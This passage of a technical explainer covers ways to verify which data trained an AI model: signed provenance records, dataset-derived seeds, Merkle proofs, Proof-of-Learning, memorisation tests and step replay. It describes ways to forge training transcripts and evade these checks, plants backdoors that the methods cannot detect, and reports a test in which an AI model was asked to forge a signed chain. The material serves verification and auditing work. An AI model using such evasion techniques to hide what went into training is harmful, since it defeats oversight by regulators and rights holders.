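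Sharif's own proposal uses a chain of signed records. In the March 2026 version, which Sharif revised in August, the first record contains the Merkle root of the training documents. The second contains the hash of the weights and the hash of the first record. If someone edits the Merkle root, the first record no longer matches the hash in the second. Later records cover quantization, deployment and individual answers from the model. Records can only contain the hashes of earlier records, because the first record can't contain the hash of a record that includes the first record's hash.

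Sharif describes the result as an unbroken chain of cryptographic evidence from training data to output. The cryptography shows that nobody has altered the records, but the developer still chooses which training record to name in the weight record. One sample record includes the field `"all_licensed": true`, and signing the record doesn't verify that claim. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a type of document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not adopted it as a standard. Sharif works for a security vendor.

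| Format or proposal | Place for a dataset hash | Who vouches for it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS | Only as a listed file | The model's publisher | In use |
| CoSAI | Recommends provenance claims and refers to OMS for the format | The claim's signer | Industry guidance |
| C2PA | Yes, as an ingredient | The manifest's signer | Published guidance |
| CycloneDX ML-BOM | Possible, but the author has to supply it | The author, if the record has a signature | Published format with limited adoption |
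| AIBoMGen | Yes, for every training job | The training platform | Proof of concept |
| Sharif | Yes, as a Merkle root | The developer | Individual draft |

### A record written by the training platform

Unlike the other entries, AIBoMGen has the training platform write the record instead of the developer. An engineer uploads a dataset, a model and training settings through a restricted interface, and cannot run any other code on the platform. A worker program in an isolated container downloads these files and trains the model. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, writes the record and signs it with the platform's key.

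This addresses the earlier case of a developer who claims dataset D but trains on D*, which is D plus 50 million pirated documents. To train on D* on the platform, the developer has to upload it, and the record will contain the hash of D*. Changing the record afterwards invalidates the platform's signature. Liu and Sharma's recording program runs on the developer's machine, whereas AIBoMGen does the recording on a machine that someone else controls.

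A single key pair signs everything, so the platform's operator, or anyone who steals the key, can still lie. Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend keeping the key in special hardware and replacing it regularly. An engineer could also try to hide code in a model file. Keras, a common machine-learning library, lets these files include a Lambda layer, which can run arbitrary code when the file loads. The platform loads the files in a safe mode inside the container, but the researchers concede that this may not be enough if someone bypasses that mode.

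A developer could cheat more simply by training on D* elsewhere, uploading the resulting weights as the starting model, and running a short job on D. The record would correctly list the hashes of the starting model and of D, but it would not show how the starting model was produced. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave linking records from successive training stages to future work. Until records can be linked, a verifier should ask for a separate record for any starting model that already contains trained weights.

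In tests on a machine with a consumer graphics card, writing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Hashing the example dataset would add more than an hour, which is still short compared with training a 7-billion-parameter model.

The restriction on code is a much greater drawback. The platform only supports classification and regression on tables and images with the TensorFlow library, so nobody could train the example model there. Large developers also write their own training programs and run them on their own computers. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform. They also expect that trusted execution environments, which can sign records in hardware, would eventually let users run more of their own code.

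### A random seed derived from the dataset

With all the methods so far, someone can delete the dataset hash and the weights stay the same. Choi and colleagues instead use the hash in the training run itself. Training normally begins with random weights and reads the data in a random order. A computer generates both from a seed, a number that the developer can usually choose freely. Choi and colleagues require the developer to compute it from the data:

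s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

Here d₁ to d_a are the records of the dataset in some starting order, H is a public hash function, and ∘ means joining values end to end. The developer chooses s_rand, a 32-bit random number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Two public generators then turn the seed into everything that is random about the run:

- W₀ = G_r(s) gives the initial weights.
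- S = G_p(s) gives the order in which training uses the records.

The developer also sets aside the last few records in this order for testing the model, so it can't pick easy ones by hand.

If the developer removes one comma from one document, that document's hash changes, so s changes, and the generators produce 7 billion different initial weights and an unrelated order for all 2 billion documents. Likewise, if a developer trains on D* and later claims D, the seed computed from D gives initial weights and an order that don't match the training run.

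Without this rule, faking a training record is easy. The developer can claim that the finished weights, or weights close to them, were the random initial weights. Statistical tests for randomness don't reliably catch this, because they are loose enough for an attacker to exploit. The developer can also make up documents that push the current weights in a chosen direction, or arrange real documents in an order that does so. It could then construct a training run on harmless-looking data that ends at weights it obtained from forbidden data.

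The derived seed makes both tricks much harder. The developer has to fix every document before it can compute the initial weights. If it later edits a document to steer step 1,000, the initial weights and the data order change too, and the edit no longer has the intended effect. The developer could still use documents that push the weights in the same direction whatever the weights' current values, but Choi and colleagues know of no way to make such documents.

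To check the seed, the verifier needs the training transcript, a record of the run that includes its data, settings and checkpoints. She hashes the documents, computes s, generates W₀, and rejects the transcript if W₀ doesn't match the first checkpoint. If she is given the hashes, she doesn't need the documents for this step. Choi and colleagues suggest building the seed from a Merkle tree so that the developer has to reveal only the records the verifier needs. Checking the data order requires later checkpoints and a statistical test, which belongs with the methods for re-executing training. The seed can't be read from the finished weights, so someone who has only those can't check it.

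A developer can still add data. In the case of the 50 million pirated documents, it can compute the seed from D, use the correct initial weights and order, and insert batches of pirated documents between the batches from D. The seed check still succeeds, so the verifier has to find the extra batches another way. AIBoMGen would record these documents, but it accepts starting weights from elsewhere. A platform could close both gaps by generating the starting weights itself from the hash of the uploaded dataset.

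### When the seed method doesn't apply

The developer has to know all the data before training starts, which rules out reinforcement learning and methods that train several models against each other. If the data arrives in large blocks, the developer can compute a new seed for each block and continue training from the current weights. Each block needs enough records that nobody can search through the possible orders. Ten records have only about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can try quickly. In fine-tuning, the base model supplies the initial weights, so the seed fixes only the order of the new data.

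The security argument also treats H as a random oracle, an idealized function that returns an independent random value for each new input and the same value whenever that input recurs. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 don't meet this definition because they are fixed procedures that anyone can inspect. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave finding a more realistic assumption to later work. No known attack on SHA-256 would let a developer steer the seed, but the argument does not prove security for any real hash function.

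A patient developer might instead try many values of s_rand with a false dataset until one run happens to end near the real weights. Each attempt would cost a full training run. Choi and colleagues also give an informal argument that the number of attempts would be hopelessly large. The units in a hidden layer of a neural network can swap places without changing what the network computes:

M₁Fᵀσ(FM₂x) = M₁σ(M₂x)

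M₁ and M₂ are the weight matrices on either side of the layer, σ is the function that each unit applies, x is the input, and F is a matrix that reorders the units. A layer with 4,096 units has 4,096! equivalent arrangements, which is a number about 13,000 digits long. Random initialization makes them all equally likely, so a new run is very unlikely to end near one particular arrangement if the arrangements are far apart.

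Choi and colleagues haven't proved this, and the argument fails for some simple models. A linear model trained on enough data ends up with nearly the same weights from any starting point, so the seed can't be inferred from them.

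## Comparing a published hash with the data

A signed manifest gives the verifier a 32-byte dataset root in place of 8 TB of documents. The verifier can't recover the documents from the root, or learn what language they are in or where they came from. Confirming a match requires hashing the same bytes again, so someone has to keep them. Some cryptographic proofs hide the data from the verifier, but the developer still has to run a computation on it. Choi and colleagues instead assume that the verifier receives the training data and can keep it secret.

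### From the documents to a match

The verifier's work has five steps:

1. She obtains the documents, any salts, and the rules for the canonical form. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, 8 TB takes about 18 hours to arrive.
2. She converts a copy of the documents to the canonical form and keeps the originals in case she has to investigate a mismatch.
3. She computes the root with software she trusts, because a program from the developer could simply display the published value.
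4. She compares all 64 hexadecimal digits of the result with the root in the manifest. Comparing only the first eight isn't safe. A developer could vary one meaningless record until a different dataset had the same eight digits, which would take a processor core a few hours.
5. She inspects the documents.

A match at the fourth step shows that she has the dataset the developer committed to, but not that the developer trained on it or that its contents are harmless.

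Nobody can read 2 billion documents, but a random sample reveals a lot about common problems. Suppose a developer honestly commits to 2.05 billion documents, of which 50 million (2.44%) are pirated. A sample of 200 documents contains at least one pirated document with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0244)^200, or about 99%. Sampling works badly for rare records. If an attacker planted 250 poisoned documents among 2 billion, a sample of a million would have only a 12% chance of including one.

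To check for particular works, the verifier can search the whole dataset. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a non-technical inspector may search only for exact strings and so miss paraphrases, translations and copies with typing errors. They also cite experiments in which language models reproduced texts even though the training data contained none of the texts' original n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). Inspection can also guide tests of the model. Choi and colleagues point out that an auditor who finds texts that could teach a model to write cyber exploits knows to test for that ability.

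### Finding the cause of a mismatch

If the roots differ, the verifier knows only that either the data differs somewhere or she built the tree differently. To learn more, she needs the developer's original tree. The developer can't make up a tree afterwards, because its nodes must hash to the root already published.

She then compares the two trees from the top down and follows only the branches that differ. With eight records, the search might go like this:

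- The nodes over records 1 to 4 match, so she can ignore that half.
- In the other half, the nodes over records 5 and 6 match, but those over 7 and 8 differ.
- The leaves for record 7 match, so record 8 is the one that changed.

In the tree over 2 billion documents, where one changed record takes at most 62 comparisons, a thousand scattered changes take at most 62,000. The pattern of differences often suggests the cause:

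| What differs | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Only the nodes above the leaves | A different rule for building the tree | Rebuild it from the same leaves |
| Every leaf | Different text encoding, line endings or salts | Correct the rule and hash one document again |
| Every leaf after a certain point | An added or missing document | Compare document hashes without their positions |
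| A few scattered leaves | Edits, redactions or damaged files | Ask for the earlier text of those documents |
| A long run of leaves | Another version of a source, or a substitution | Obtain the original files from someone else |

The verifier can test an innocent explanation for a mismatch by undoing the claimed change and hashing the record again. For example, if the developer says that an archive replaced curly quotation marks with straight ones in record 8, she restores the curly ones. If the new hash matches the published leaf, the explanation is correct, because nobody could feasibly find another text with that hash. But if no copy of the earlier text survives, she can tell from the leaf only which record differs, not what changed. She then can't distinguish a damaged disk from a deliberate substitution, and should report the mismatch as unexplained.

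### Proofs about single records

Some questions don't require the whole dataset, such as the novelist's question of whether her book is in it. Shen and colleagues use the term "membership access" for letting someone submit a document and receive a yes or no. They note that checking the answers requires the actual training data. A published root removes part of that difficulty, because the developer can support a "yes" with the 992-byte inclusion proof described earlier.

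Inclusion proofs also let the verifier sample the dataset without receiving all of it. The verifier picks 200 leaf numbers at random, and the developer sends those documents with their proofs, about 1 MB in all. The developer can't substitute more acceptable documents, because they wouldn't match the root. If the developer fails to produce a chosen document, the verifier should count that against it.

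A "no" requires a tree whose records are in sorted order. Take four documents whose hashes, shortened to two digits, are 12, 27, 45 and 80. The novelist's book hashes to 31. To show that it is absent, the developer gives her two inclusion proofs:

- Hash 27 is at position 2. The proof contains the leaf at position 1 and the node over positions 3 and 4.
- Hash 45 is at position 3. The proof contains the leaf at position 4 and the node over positions 1 and 2.

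The order in which she joins the hashes confirms the positions. No entry can lie between positions 2 and 3, and in a sorted list 31 could only lie there, so the book is absent. For 2 billion documents, the two hashes and their proofs take up about 2 KB.

This proof works only if the developer sorted the list. If the real order is 27, 45, 12, 31, the developer can show her 27 and 45 at positions 1 and 2, and 31 will appear absent even though it is at position 4. Both proofs contain only the combined node over positions 3 and 4, so she never sees the leaf for her book. Someone with the full list would notice that it isn't sorted. Meiklejohn and colleagues avoid the problem with a Patricia tree, in which the digits of a record's key determine its path down from the root. Each key has only one possible place, so the developer can prove a record is absent by showing that the path for its key leads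 to no record.

Either method reveals something about neighbouring records. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore assign places with a verifiable random function, which only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. For a record x and a secret key sk, the developer computes

y = H₁(x)^sk

and hashes y to get the record's place in the tree. H₁ is a hash function whose outputs belong to a mathematical group, a set of elements that can be multiplied together. The developer publishes g^sk, where g is a fixed element of the group. For each query, it proves that the same sk turns g into g^sk and H₁(x) into y, without revealing sk. An outsider can't work out where a guessed record would be, and the developer can't pick a convenient empty place and claim that the record belongs there. The leaves contain salted commitments, so they reveal nothing about the text. The secrecy of the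 places rests on a standard assumption in cryptography, the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption. Making or checking a proof takes tens of microseconds, even with 100 million entries.

### What an absence proof leaves open

The developer's copy of the novel may have a different title page or a few scanning errors. The hash of the novelist's own file is then absent from the tree, and the developer can prove this even though the tree contains her book. Shen and colleagues consider this dependence on exact matches a key drawback of cryptographic methods, and suggest that these methods may mainly suit data with a unique representation, such as metadata and timestamps. Hashing short overlapping passages helps with copying errors, but not with translations.

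Absence from the committed set also does not prove absence from training, as the earlier case of the 50 million pirated documents showed. The novel can affect the weights even if every statement in the manifest is true. The root may cover only the fine-tuning data, while the base model had already learned from the novel, or the dataset may contain text generated by another model that had trained on it.

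Meiklejohn and colleagues accept that a proof may cover only one stage of training, and suggest that this can still be useful. Someone who fine-tunes an image model on a few hundred pictures could prove that they include no new copyrighted images, and leave the base model for others to examine. This division of labour is fair as long as the claim mentions only the added data.

Shen and colleagues distinguish precision (whether the developer really used the data it disclosed) from recall (whether it disclosed all the data it used). The novelist's question is about recall, which they consider very difficult to check when nobody knows which undisclosed data to test for. An inclusion proof is better evidence for her than an absence proof, because a developer has little reason to falsely admit that it held a pirated book. But a developer that wants to advertise expensive licensed data has a reason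 to overstate what it used.

### Who gets to see the data

The simplest arrangement is to publish everything. EleutherAI, a research group, publishes the exact data order for its Pythia language models, which is why Choi and colleagues used them in their experiments. Commercial developers rarely publish this much, so under most proposals, fewer people receive the data.

| Arrangement | Who can recompute the root | Main weakness |
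|---|---|---|
| Public download | Anyone with enough storage | Spreads copyrighted and personal material |
| Auditor under confidentiality | The auditor | The public has to trust the auditor, who may leak the data |
| Isolated computer | An auditor, on a machine both sides trust | Both sides have to agree on the hardware and software |
| Escrow | The escrow agent, and later a court | The developer decides what to deposit |
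| Data trust | The trust that supplied the data | Cost, and pressure from companies or government |

An auditor can be a regulator, a private firm or a party to a lawsuit. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case that Shen and colleagues discuss, a US district court allowed the owners of the works to inspect training data. If a developer has published a root before such a dispute, the inspectors can hash the data they receive and detect whether anyone has removed documents since publication. Without a root, they have to accept the developer's assurance that it is showing them the right data.

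Choi and colleagues suggest that developers who don't want the data to leave their control use a cluster that has no outside connection and that both sides trust. The developer would send the verifier only hashes of the data and weights, and load the full files onto the cluster. The verifier's software would recompute the root there and run the other tests. The developer has to be sure that this software doesn't copy documents into its report, and the verifier has to be sure that the cluster runs it.

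With escrow, an independent agent stores a copy of the dataset, computes the root when it arrives, and releases the copy only under agreed conditions. This protects against the developer later losing the data, by accident or on purpose.

A data trust would instead supply the data to the developer. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national public body that would collect text from the internet and data from human annotators, and license both to commercial developers for a share of revenue. Since the trust would already have the bytes, it could compute the root without the developer's help.

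The trust would still have to find out whether developers trained on this data and nothing else. Chan and colleagues propose planting secret pairs in the data, each an input and the response a model should learn to give to it. The pairs must be hard to find in the data, a model must learn them in a single pass, models trained on other data must rarely produce them, and they must not noticeably reduce performance. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether any method meets these requirements. A developer that trained on its own data as well as the trust's would also pass this test. If the trust planted different pairs in each developer's copy to trace leaks, each copy would have a different root, and the trust would have to record which developer received which copy.

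Chan and colleagues expect verification to be expensive and admit that the trust could do little to prevent leaks beyond threatening punishment. They warn that companies might lobby or corrupt the trust's board, and that a government that funded the trust might demand access for its intelligence services. They would reserve part of the licence revenue to make the trust less dependent on the state. An escrow agent would need far less money and political support, and would be enough to check a root.

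### Objections to giving access

Giving a verifier 8 TB of web pages and books creates another copy of the copyrighted works and personal information in them. Having an auditor work on the developer's machine avoids the extra copy, but the auditor still sees the contents.

Developers also treat their choice of data as a trade secret. According to Shen and colleagues, opponents of a California disclosure bill argued that revealing training data could hinder competition, and legislators reduced the required "description" of the datasets to a "high-level summary". This is a strong objection to giving competitors 8 TB of carefully selected text, but a weak one to publishing a root, which reveals neither the sources nor their proportions.

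The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people demand in some circumstances that a company erase their personal data. If the developer erases a document after training, nobody can recompute the root from the remaining documents alone. With a Merkle tree, the developer can keep the erased document's 32-byte leaf, so a verifier can still recompute the root and check all the other documents. The developer should also erase the document's salt, because anyone with the salt and the leaf could test guesses about the text. It can't erase just one salt if it computes them all from a single key, so a developer who expects erasure requests should store separate random salts.

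A dishonest developer could claim that the law forced it to erase exactly the documents a verifier wants to see. A dated public log of erased leaf numbers would show how many documents were erased, and whether each was erased before or after the verifier asked for access.

The case for disclosure is that many people need the information. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) mentions copyright holders, people whose personal data developers collected, companies that build on a model, and researchers. They don't all need the same access. According to Shen and colleagues, checking whether a model's training data included a particular person requires only membership access, whereas judging whether the data represent a population requires a large random sample or the full dataset. Inclusion proofs can support both membership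 answers and samples, so relatively few checks face the strongest objections, which concern handing over the full dataset.

### What EU and California law require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of the content used to train them. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Act gave providers of models already on the market by then until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

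The summary covers every stage of training and follows a template from the European Commission. Providers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains. For each type of data, such as text or images, providers choose one of three broad ranges for the amount. They don't have to identify individual works or disclose the exact mix of sources. They have to name private datasets from third parties only if the datasets are already publicly known. So if the novelist's book came from a small pirate site, the site's name may not appear in the summary. The Commission recommends but doesn't require that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain.

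The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office will not check whether a provider used a specific work. Few providers published summaries in the first months. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider.

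California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. As Shen and colleagues describe it, the summary covers the sources, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted, licensed, personal or synthetic material. The law sets no standard format and names no agency to enforce it. Enforcement will probably fall to the state's attorney general under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they can't collect those penalties. Since an honest summary may lead to a copyright suit, Shen and colleagues think some developers may rationally decide not to comply.

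Neither the Commission's notice nor Shen and colleagues' account of AB 2013 mentions a requirement to publish a hash. Shen and colleagues also found no current policy that requires membership access. A summary can name a public dataset without showing which version the developer used or what they filtered out. The EU template has optional fields for further information, where a provider could enter the dataset root and the rules for the dataset's canonical form.

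## Checking by re-execution that the weights came from the data

A verifier who has recomputed the dataset root knows which documents the developer committed to, but not whether training on them produced the weights. The most direct test is to train the model again on those documents and compare the weights. Few verifiers could afford that, and even an honest developer's model could fail the comparison, because the same training run gives slightly different weights on different hardware. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to re-run only a small part of the training, and to tell whether a mismatch comes from hardware or from cheating.

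### Training the whole model again

By a common estimate, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The example model would therefore need 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10^22, operations. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs, the processors that train most large models, would take about 58 hours if each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations per second. A regulator might pay to repeat the training once, after a serious complaint, but not for every model on the market.

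Even a checker who can afford to repeat the training may get different weights because of hardware noise. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 at 32-bit precision. In that order, the first two numbers cancel and leave 0.2. If the computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 first and then −0.1, the total differs in the last binary place. A GPU divides a large sum among thousands of threads, and different types of GPU divide it differently. Delays in reading memory can also change the order. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so these tiny differences build up.

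Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, once on each of three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. The three models classified between 89.9% and 90.7% of the test images correctly. Models with such similar accuracy can still give very different predictions for a particular image.

Runs on a single type of GPU did repeat exactly. Liu and Sharma also got bit-identical results when they repeated the beginning of a small training run on the same hardware. Choi and colleagues' claim that no two runs produce identical weights therefore seems too strong for small models on matching hardware. But a verifier seldom has the developer's hardware, and a single different bit changes the hash of the weights. So she has to accept weights that are close but not identical, or find a way to remove the noise.

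### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed accepting weights that are close enough. They were thinking mainly of ownership disputes, in which the owner of a stolen model could produce a record of the training that the thief wouldn't have. During training, the developer saves:

- the weights, once every k steps;
- the numbers of the records in each batch, and a hash of the batch;
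- the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

The developer encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The verifier checks it in four steps:

1. She examines the initial weights. If the developer says they were random, she applies a statistical test. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own record.
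2. She measures the distance between each checkpoint and the next, and picks the pairs that are furthest apart.
3. For each chosen pair, she obtains the batches and checks their hashes. She then loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the k steps, which gives her own version, W′, of the later checkpoint W.
4. She accepts the pair if d(W′, W) ≤ δ, where d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance.

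Jia and colleagues test the largest changes because genuine updates tend to be small, while a forger who wants to save work tends to leave big jumps. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a record as valid only if every recorded step is within the tolerance, so a verifier who tests a few steps has to infer whether the rest are too.

With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the example run produces 500 checkpoints of 14 GB each, or 7 TB in total, plus the running averages that most training methods keep for every weight (the optimizer state). Repeating five of the 500 segments takes 1% of the original computation and requires about 80 GB of the documents.

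The tolerance can also let a dishonest developer hide small changes to the weights. Suppose the weights move a distance of 10 between two checkpoints, and honest re-runs on different GPUs end within 0.3 of each other. The verifier sets δ at 0.5 to avoid rejecting honest runs. A re-run that ends 4 away from the reported checkpoint shows that the record is false, but a developer whose undeclared data moved the weights by only 0.4 may pass.

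The security goal is also too narrow for the novelist's purpose. Jia and colleagues want forging a record to take at least as much computation as training the model, which deters a thief who hopes to avoid that work. A developer hiding pirated books has already trained the model, and may be willing to use more computation to conceal what went into it.

### Ways to fake a training transcript

Critics soon attacked the scheme, one of them under the title *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). Srivastava and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to the tolerance, because forgers can exploit the room it leaves for hardware noise. The dataset-derived seed described earlier guards against hand-picked initial weights and tailored data. By 2023, researchers had described four other types of false transcript:

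- splices, which join the beginning of one run to the end of another;
- interpolations, which fill a gap with checkpoints that the developer calculated instead of training;
- omissions, where the run skipped some of the data in the transcript;
- additions, where the run used data that the transcript doesn't mention.

### The memorisation test

Retraining is too expensive to apply to every segment, so Choi and colleagues looked for something cheaper. They found that a language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and that this effect then fades. They define the memorisation of a record d by weights W as

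M(d, W) = average loss on held-out records − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and the held-out records are ones that the developer kept out of training. If the developer really used d between two checkpoints, M should jump from the earlier checkpoint to the later one.

Their main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. These models were small even by 2023 standards.

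Testing 1% of the records in each segment was enough to see the effect. For every 100 records in a segment, the verifier picks one and computes its loss at two checkpoints. She also computes the loss for one held-out record and one record from elsewhere in the training data. Each of these four predictions takes about a third as much compute as training on a record, so the new tests take 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3%, of the compute used for the original training. Retraining suspicious segments takes additional compute.

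The records from elsewhere help her check the order of the data. She counts how many of the segment's records show a bigger jump than the median record in the whole dataset. If the developer had listed records at random, about half would, and the chance of 65 or more out of 100 would be about 0.2%.

Splices are detectable because the weights move much further than in neighbouring segments and memorisation of all earlier data ends abruptly. Interpolated checkpoints divide the movement into smaller steps, but they lack the peak in memorisation that real training on the claimed data produces.

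To check for omissions, the verifier counts the segment's records with a very small jump, for example one in the bottom 10% of jumps among held-out records. The share of the segment's records below this line, divided by 10%, gives an upper limit on the share that the developer skipped. Suppose that 1% of records fall below the line in an honestly trained segment, which gives a limit of 10%. If the developer skipped half the segment, about 5.5% would fall below it (the average of 1% and 10%), and the limit would be 55%. Choi and colleagues simulated runs that skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, and report that this estimate distinguished even small omissions from honest training. Because it is only an upper limit, the verifier still has to retrain the segment to prove that something is missing.

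None of this reveals additions, because the verifier can't test documents she doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to a single segment, either 50% more web text or 5% more data as GitHub code. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual, but the weights moved further than in other segments, and retraining confirmed that they didn't match the declared data. A developer could hide the extra movement by leaving out as much declared data as it adds, but the verifier could then look for the omission.

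The method misses small additions. A segment in this experiment held about 490 million tokens, so adding 5% means roughly 25 million tokens, or 250 novels of 100,000 tokens each, while the novelist is looking for one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). If a developer spreads additions over the whole run, no segment stands out, so Choi and colleagues also retrain some segments chosen at random. In the earlier case of the 50 million pirated documents, they would have to detect about 2.5% of extra text in each segment, which is less than they tested.

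The memorisation effect was stronger in larger models, but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. The verifier also needs hardware that can repeat a segment. If she has none, Choi and colleagues suggest asking the developer to repeat the segment and save checkpoints at shorter intervals, until the pieces are small enough for her to check.

### Removing the hardware noise

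Srivastava and colleagues remove the tolerance by making two different GPUs produce exactly the same weights. They call their scheme optimistic because an auditor repeats the entire training run only if a customer suspects something.

The developer and the auditor both calculate at a higher precision than the model needs and round the result after every layer of the network. Hardware noise affects only the last digits, so rounding usually removes it. Rounding fails when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999 and the other gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. To prevent this, the developer logs the direction of its rounding, and the auditor rounds the same way.

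If the auditor copied the developer's rounding direction every time, this would cause new errors. Suppose the developer's GPU gets 3.0001 and rounds down to 3. If the auditor's GPU gets 2.9999 and also rounds down, it ends up with 2. The developer therefore logs "ignore" whenever a result is close to a rounded value.

During training, the developer hashes the weights at each checkpoint and builds a Merkle tree over the hashes. The auditor repeats the training, builds a tree the same way and compares the roots. If the roots differ, the two sides look for the first checkpoint on which they disagree. Each checkpoint depends on the one before it, so all later hashes differ too, and a binary search can find the first disagreement among 500 checkpoints in nine steps. A judge with little computing power can then repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to decide who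 is right. This protects the developer from a false accusation. A developer who refuses to disclose a hash fails the audit.

In tests, ResNet-50 and a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 came out identical on all three types of GPU. The developer's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed rounding log was 18 to 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 91 to 96 MB for ResNet-50. Saving GPT-2's weights at every step, as Proof-of-Learning would require for low error rates, takes 2.78 GB per step. The auditor had to correct her rounding only about 20 to 25 times per step, so she used almost none of the log.

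Even so, the logs are very large. The ResNet-50 run has about 78,000 steps, so its log would fill more than 7 TB, though the model's weights take up less than 100 MB. Each GPT-2 step processed 512 tokens, so the log grows by nearly 40 KB per token. At that rate, the 2 trillion tokens in the example would produce 70 to 80 petabytes, and a larger model has more intermediate results to log for each token. Srivastava and colleagues also leave training across many machines to future work.

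For small models, this is the strictest of these checks, because training on even one undeclared sentence would change the hash of the weights. The developer has some freedom in the few cases where a result lies near a rounding boundary, since the auditor follows the log there. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, but they want more research on it. The scheme also needs at least one honest auditor who can see the data and afford to repeat the whole training run.

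### Checking steps during training

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma moved the re-execution into the training run itself. As described earlier, a recording program beside the training code hashes every batch and adds it to a signed chain. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program records the hash of the batch, along with short fingerprints of the current weights and of the optimizer state.
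2. The developer's code carries out the step.
3. The program records the fingerprints of the new weights and the new state.
4. It computes a random number from everything recorded so far and a secret value. With probability 1%, this number selects the step for replay.
5. If so, the program restores the earlier weights and state, repeats the step with the recorded batch and compares the results.

The program chooses which steps to replay only after the developer has recorded them, so the developer can't be honest on just those steps. The fingerprint recorded after one step must also match the one recorded before the next, which prevents the developer from adding extra training between two entries. To use undeclared data, the developer has to train on one batch while recording another.

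The weights' fingerprint has to be quick to compute, because the program needs it at every step. Liu and Sharma use a projection, which multiplies each row of weights by a few fixed directions, and then hash the result. For a row of two weights and the single direction (0.6, 0.8), it works like this:

- The weights (3, 5) give 3 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.8.
- Changing the first weight gives (4, 5), and the result rises to 6.4.
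- Changing both weights to (7, 2) gives 5.8 again, so the projection misses this change.

Here, a change to only one weight is always detected, and only particular combinations of changes to both weights go undetected. With l random directions, an undetected change must alter at least l + 1 weights in a row. Liu and Sharma tried to exploit this by adjusting the weights of a model with 100 million parameters to change its answers on chosen texts while keeping the projection the same. Comparing projections still detected every altered model for which they report results.

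The verifier receives the finished chain, the initial weights and the final weights. She checks the signatures, the match between neighbouring entries, the random selections, the recorded replays and the fingerprint of the final weights. The developer's machine has already done the replays, so she doesn't need the documents or a GPU. She can process the chain as it arrives, without storing it.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest on two GPUs took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. Most of the extra time goes into copying the optimizer state and writing the chain. At the same slowdown, the example model's 58 hours would become 69, but they timed stretches of only 100 million tokens and didn't test a large cluster.

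### A concealed program on the developer's machine

The chain is only as trustworthy as the program that writes it. In the version Liu and Sharma use for their security proofs, a cryptographic proof shows that the program ran correctly. The practical version saves time by instead using white-box cryptography, which hides the secret keys inside a deliberately scrambled program. The earlier assumption that the developer can't forge or modify the program also rules out extracting its code.

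This is a strong assumption, because the developer owns the machine and can read its memory, run the program as often as it likes and study it for months before the real run begins. All the signatures depend on one long-lived key, so anyone who extracted it could sign a chain for a training run that never happened, and the verifier could not detect it. The program also shares a Python environment with the developer's own code. Liu and Sharma check for signs of tampering there, but describe this protection as best-effort.

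Their only attempt to break the program was to give a copy to an AI model, Kimi K3, and ask it to produce a valid chain for a model trained partly on undeclared data. Kimi K3 had not succeeded after eight hours. They didn't commission a professional security audit, and they don't claim that the program is completely secure. One failed attempt is weak evidence about what a team of engineers could do in a year.

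The assumption is easier to accept for Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard, where researchers compare training methods and gain little by cheating. A developer who faces a large copyright claim has much more reason to attack the program, so the verifier would want it to run on hardware that the developer can't inspect.

### How many altered steps the replays find

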